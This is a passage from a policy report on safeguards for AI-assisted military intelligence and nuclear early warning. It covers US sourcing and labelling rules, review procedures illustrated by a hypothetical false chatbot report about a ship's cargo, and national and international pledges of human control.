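The sourcing rule also has an exception for crises and time-sensitive military operations, which lets an agency send out a report first and supply the missing sources up to 30 days later. A boarding would be over by then, and commanders act fastest on these reports, so the exception removes the check where it would be most useful. A better exception would let the analyst omit most endnotes but require one for the claim that justifies the operation.

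In December 2024, ODNI added a standard on citing open sources and AI. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines* reports that the standard covers AI-generated reports, classifiers and generative AI. A former ODNI official told Federal News Network that it made open sources much easier to cite. ODNI's January 2025 AI directive requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must also keep the AI's output traceable to its inputs as far as practicable, and their staff must be able to reject its findings.

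The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, has gone furthest in public with labels. It puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on products that no person has touched (Freedberg, Breaking Defense, 2025). According to ExecutiveGov, Frank Whitworth, then its director, thought the president and commanders needed to understand the label. But the false report on the Chinese ship would not have carried the label, because an analyst handled the report. A report produced by both a person and a machine may be more misleading than a fully automatic one, since readers may assume that the person checked the machine's work.

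Labeling a report as AI-assisted is quick. The label doesn't catch errors by itself, but it can prompt a reader to ask who verified the report. If AI influences most reports, however, most will carry the label and readers will probably stop noticing it. A label that distinguished "AI corrected the grammar" from "AI identified the cargo" would be more useful.

It is unclear whether any of these rules covered the ship report. They apply to the intelligence agencies, and the analyst worked for a special operations command. The sourcing rule covers only the types of report that each agency designates. The AI directive mostly exempts free public tools that staff use lawfully. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was commercially available or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in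 the Chinese state-run Global Times. Typing secret intercepts into a public chatbot would presumably have broken other rules.

If the sourcing rule did apply and the analyst cited the chatbot, the command should still have the conversation, because agencies must keep a record of short-lived sources, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year. Under that rule, investigators would have until the spring of 2027 before the command could delete it.

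The rules may change again. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was drafting a policy framework and standards for AI in cybersecurity and other tools. Its stated purpose was to speed up adoption, and the article does not mention new checks on accuracy.

### A second analyst who sees the sources first

A second analyst could read the source documents that busy recipients skip. A reviewer who sees the AI's conclusion first knows what to look for in the documents and may find it even if the evidence is weak. It would probably be better to give the reviewer only the question and the raw sources, ask for a written answer, and then reveal the AI's conclusion. If the two differ, the analysts hold the report until they have worked out why.

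This procedure should be good at catching connections that the sources don't support. It will miss errors in the sources and any mistake that both the AI and the reviewer would make, such as assuming that a certain kind of pump has only one use. The reviewer also has to see more than the documents the AI selected. If the AI chose three documents out of a thousand, those three may fit its conclusion while several others contradict it.

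People who write down their own answer before seeing advice can still follow bad advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer first, and some still switched to a wrong one. The researchers did not compare them with people who saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show how much answering first helps.

The review takes roughly as long as reading the sources again, perhaps an hour for a short report and days for a long one. An agency would not have time to review everything it writes this way. It could require the review only when someone proposes to use force because of a report, since a mistake does the most harm then.

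### The checks applied to a report on a ship's cargo

The invented ship with 40 vacuum pumps can show when each check would take effect. At 8:00, an analyst gives a chatbot the manifest, the trade-journal article on enrichment plants and the intercepted question about a "special order". The chatbot replies that the ship is carrying equipment for an enrichment plant. The analyst has the chatbot rewrite this as a standard report, which the analyst plans to send at 9:00. A commander will read the report at noon and order a boarding, the aircraft will take off at 18:00, and the team will board at 20:00.

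| Check | When it takes effect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Months earlier | Might reveal that the chatbot answers questions its documents can't settle |
| Doing the work without AI | 8:00 to 9:00 | The analyst reads the three documents and may never make the connection |
| A second model | A minute after the first answer | Might make the same connection from the same documents |
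| An AI that argues against the finding | A minute after the first answer | Would probably mention that food-packing plants use vacuum pumps too |
| Directive 203 | While the analyst drafts | Stops the report if the analyst honestly separates facts from conclusions |
| Second analyst, sources first | 9:00 to 10:00 | Would probably stop the report |
| AI label | Noon | Might lead the commander to ask who checked the report |
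| Links to sources | Noon | Stops the boarding if a staff officer opens them |
| A different kind of evidence | Afternoon or later | Could settle what the pumps are for |

The second analyst is the best safeguard here. They read the three documents without seeing the chatbot's answer, find 40 pumps, a general article and a vague remark, and write that the purpose of the cargo is unknown. The chatbot's finding then looks odd, and the report is stopped two hours before the commander would have seen it. Opening the links to the sources at noon could also catch the mistake, in about ten minutes. But if the analyst used the 30-day exception, there might be no links to open, and the next chance to catch the mistake would depend on somebody becoming suspicious.

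The nearest equivalent to dual phenomenology is a different kind of evidence, but that evidence must distinguish between the two explanations. A radiation detector would find nothing on the ship whether the pumps were for uranium or for sausages, because new pumps aren't radioactive. The buyer's order or the manufacturer's specification would be much more informative.

Waiting an hour for the second analyst carries little risk in this case. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 15 nautical miles in that time, so if the cargo really were for an enrichment plant, the boarding team could still catch the ship unless it was about to enter port.

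None of the checks on the text would catch an error in the manifest. If a clerk had typed "vacuum pumps" for crates of water pumps, the sources would support the word, the links would work and both analysts would repeat the mistake. Someone would have to open a crate, and if no one boarded the ship, that might mean waiting several days for it to reach a port where officials were willing to inspect it.

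## National rules and agreements between states

An armed force can skip any of these checks unless a law, an order or an agreement requires them. Most of the rules governments have written on AI and nuclear weapons cover the decision to launch, and far fewer cover the warnings and intelligence reports that lead to it.

### What American law protects

In December 2024, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for 2025, which addresses the subject in section 1638. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress gives its opinion that AI offers opportunities to strengthen "early warning networks". It also declares a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive human action is a deliberate step, such as an officer turning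 a key.

Read literally, section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA protects the steps that follow the President's decision but does not limit what information the President may receive from software beforehand. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped write the provision, describes it as allowing AI in early warning while keeping final authorisation under human control. That is probably what Congress intended, but the section is a statement of policy and sets no tests, reporting requirements or penalties.

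The executive branch had gone further. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover the work of the officer who assesses a missile warning. In October 2024, a White House framework used similar wording to prohibit national security agencies from taking the human out of the loop.

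President Trump withdrew that framework in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the Biden administration's main memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance", which included the framework. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex within 90 days, so a secret rule may have replaced the old one. Section 1638 remains in force because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum, but it is narrower than the framework was.

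The change also affects intelligence work, because ODNI's directive on AI took its minimum practices from the same framework. It is unclear whether agencies must still follow those practices.

### Principles and pressure for speed

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles requiring its use of AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles apply to all AI the department uses, from a missile classifier to an analyst's chatbot, but they set no maximum error rate and do not specify who must check a system's output.

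In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI Acceleration Strategy that required the department to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. The strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect AI. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could include most of the Pentagon's own rules on testing and approval, but not section 1638.

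In a month, testers can ask a chatbot thousands of questions, but they can't learn how analysts will use it or which errors analysts will miss. A 30-day trial of missile-warning software would be nearly useless because, at the rate the Space Force reported in 2023, it would include only five or six real events.

The June memorandum continues this push but also orders some safeguards. It gave the Pentagon and ODNI 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI and to develop training on what current systems can and cannot do. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum an outdated burden on adoption. Neither document discusses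 the accuracy of warnings. The new testing methods matter most for that accuracy, but the agencies may keep them classified.

### What Congress has added and proposed

The defence authorisation act for 2026 deals with intelligence work more directly. ARI, an advocacy group that helped shape parts of the act, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that section 6602 has the intelligence agencies track how their AI performs and document its limitations, where its data comes from and continuing tests. This could have given the agencies figures on how often their chatbots make unsupported statements. Like ODNI's rules, however, it may not have applied to the special operations analyst who wrote the ship report. The act does not seem to cover AI in nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* surveys the act's nuclear provisions, which cover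 missiles, bombers and new warheads, and lists none on AI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule in June 2026, in its draft of the 2027 act. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Unlike section 1638, this is a ban and covers the decision itself, but it doesn't cover the use of AI in early-warning systems.

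Other parts of the draft could do more about accidental errors. Military AI systems would have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets, which would have helped investigators in Minab. The Pentagon would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show how often errors like the ship report occur. Its testing office would have to make sure the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

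A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand covers more of the steps that lead up to a launch decision. The text that Gillibrand's office (2026) published treats AI as "high-consequence" if the military uses it in NC3, in intelligence for lethal targeting or in decision support for time-sensitive operations. This definition would probably have covered both 2026 cases. The committee left out her proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, so none of the new rules for 2027 was law yet.

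### Nuclear fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review examines the whole nuclear system instead of regulating one step. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

The United States held the first such review after the Cold War. In December 1990 the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, appointed a five-member committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. It concluded that better safeguards were possible, and the Navy later added coded locks to its missile submarines. Those locks guard against a crew that launches without orders, but not against a president who gives a valid order because of a false alarm.

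Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for 2022, citing new threats from cyberattacks and in space. The Pentagon said the review would cover nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that provide warning and assess attacks, so its scope includes false alarms. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings, and outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers considered AI. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but the Pentagon could still publish a summary of how many recommendations the reviewers made and how many it had carried out.

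In September 2026 Isabelle Williams argued in a Nuclear Threat Initiative article that every nuclear-armed country needs a new review that includes AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. She thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. She also points out that developers of the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

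Her case is strong on scope. A review could follow one alert from the satellite to the President and find each point where a model changes, combines or removes information. It could also include ordinary intelligence software, which a rule on launch decisions would not cover. A government can do all this without an agreement with other states or foreign inspectors.

The long gap between reviews is a weakness. About thirty years passed between the two American reviews, and software updated monthly would go through about 360 versions in that time. Findings about any one version of an AI system would soon be out of date, so a review would have to set conditions for later versions, such as repeating certain tests before each update.

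### Pledges of human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest pledge by nuclear-armed states. In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting. Neither commitment is a treaty or provides for inspections.

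| Commitment | Who made it | What people must control | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, July 2022 | France, UK, US | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Yes, if assessing a warning counts as critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | US, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | US Congress | Execution of the President's decisions | No |
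| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Not yet law | The decision to launch or detonate | No |

SIPRI reported in June 2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly pledged to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. Russia has not joined either pledge between nuclear powers.

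States that agree on human control may mean different things by it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad support for human control but no clear definition of which actions it covers. One government may mean that a person must approve each step, while another may accept a person watching the machine and being able to interrupt it. In a missile warning, the first interpretation would have an officer confirm each track, while the second would let the software send its assessment to leaders unless somebody stopped it within seconds.

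### The United Nations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024. A year later it adopted one specifically on nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, resolution 80/23). This resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI. It covers early warning because NC3 includes the means of detecting an attack. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding on states.

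According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, 44 abstained and nine voted against, including France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan did not vote for it either.

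Three of the states that opposed the resolution had promised human control in 2022, so their votes don't show that they want machines to run their nuclear forces. They may have objected to its scope, because it applies to entire systems instead of critical actions. They may also have disliked its opening, which calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. RSIS still considers the resolution useful as a platform for further talks, although the states that would have to change their systems withheld support.

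The NPT is another forum, and its parties include five nuclear-armed states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its review conferences work by consensus, so any of the five can block a sentence on AI. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, and the 2026 conference met in New York in April and May under the same rule. Any agreement on AI at such a conference would be a political commitment, and it wouldn't cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

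### Hotlines, launch notices and shared data

Older agreements deal with false alarms more directly than the AI pledges do, because they help governments find out what happened. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and if this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement applies whether the cause is a falling rocket body or a software fault, so it would also cover an AI error that produced an unexplained missile track.

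| Tool | Parties | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline for leaders, 1963 | US, Russia | In place |
| Notices of unexplained warnings, 1971 | US, Russia | In force |
| Notices of long-range missile launches, 1988 | US, Russia | Russia said in 2023 that it would continue them |
| Hague Code of Conduct, with launch notices, 2002 | More than 140 states, not including China | Operating, but voluntary |
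| Notices of ballistic missile tests, 2005 | India, Pakistan | In force |
| New START treaty notices, 2011 | US, Russia | Ended when the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Joint warning centre, 2000 | US, Russia | Never opened |

Launch notices work best when there is a real rocket. Under the 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range test, including the launch area and expected impact area. In November 2024 Russia warned the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, so the channel worked even during a war. China and the United States then had no comparable agreement, although China gave some notice of a long-range test over the Pacific that September.

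A launch notice is useful only if the right crew receives it, as the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident showed. A warning system could easily match each new track against a list of announced launches and show the result to the crew. It should not delete matching tracks without telling the crew, since a real attack might start from an announced test site.

No notice could have explained the alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983, because nobody had launched anything. In such a case a government has to ask the other side, which it can do over the hotline. But a leader with less than ten minutes may not have time to send a message, wait for a translation and judge whether the answer is honest. A hotline is more useful in a slower crisis. If Westland had explained at 7:00 why it was scattering its bombers, Eastland would have had the explanation half an hour before its satellites detected the bombers.

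Governments don't always use the communication lines they have. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly admitted the mistake two days later. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. The missile carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate. The agreement on missile tests did not apply because it covers only ballistic missiles.

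The most ambitious tool was the Joint Data Exchange Center, which Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to open in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have worked there together, exchanging data from their countries' warning systems. Officers from both countries had already worked together successfully at a temporary centre in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments worried that computers would mishandle the date. The permanent centre stalled over taxes and legal liability, and then relations worsened.

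Sharing data would add a second warning system designed by another country, so the two would probably make different mistakes, unless both used AI models trained on similar simulations. Lack of trust is a bigger limitation, because Russian officers who suspected an American attack would have little reason to believe American data showing that no missiles were coming. The centre would have been most convincing about launches by other countries, or when one side's data confirmed something the other would rather have hidden.

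### The Trump and Xi meeting

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, about a week after CNN reported on the Chinese ship. They agreed to set up a new channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) adds that the meeting started a US-China dialogue on AI but left the hardest disputes unresolved, including Taiwan and competition over technology.

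Both results could help after a mistake. If American forces had boarded the ship, an agreed contact would have made it easier to tell Chinese officials that the report was false and to stop either side from sending more forces. But it is unclear whether an "AI-related incident" includes a military intelligence error. American officials might also hesitate to admit that a chatbot had helped cause a boarding. As CBS News describes them, neither result limits how armed forces use AI before an incident.

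### Whether a narrow pledge is enough

A leader can keep the final decision and still depend on AI for every fact behind it. Williams argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be in that situation, or when events move so fast that people need AI to keep up. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes the problem worse. The exchange between Westland and Eastland could have happened even if both countries had signed the Biden and Xi pledge and kept it throughout.

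Defenders of a narrow pledge reply that rivals can agree on it, whereas nobody could verify a broad one. The point about agreement has some support. China and the United States accepted the narrow wording, and no nuclear-armed state voted for the broad UN text. The United States also included "informing" in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped the whole nuclear commitment from the version it opened to other states that November. But nuclear-armed states can accept a broader pledge. France, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to one that included "informing" in 2022, although they are allies and left "critical" undefined.

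The point about verification is weaker because nobody can verify the narrow pledge either. Neither American nor Chinese inspectors can examine how the other country orders a launch. Leaders find the pledge easy to accept mainly because they want to keep control of launch decisions. The pledge still has some value because it makes a fully automatic launch system harder to justify at home and abroad.

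Verification also matters less here than in a treaty that limits missiles, where a country that scraps its missiles while its rival cheats becomes weaker. Keeping a sensor display separate from the AI better protects a country against its own false alarms, whatever its rival does. The separation may slow the country down somewhat, and a government that fears a surprise attack may refuse to accept that. Other governments have good reason to adopt the safeguard even if their rivals don't.

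Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear-armed states identify the specific features of AI systems that they find destabilising and start with goals they can reach soon. One possibility is a rule that no leader receives a warning of nuclear attack until an officer has checked it against sensor data that no AI model has combined or filtered. This is much more precise than a requirement for "human control", and a government could publish the rule without revealing how its sensors work. American crews can already use separate satellite and radar reports, so the rule might require little change in the United States today. It would become harder to follow as machine learning is increasingly used to process each sensor's data, because the armed forces would then have to maintain an older way of reading that data and keep training people to use it.
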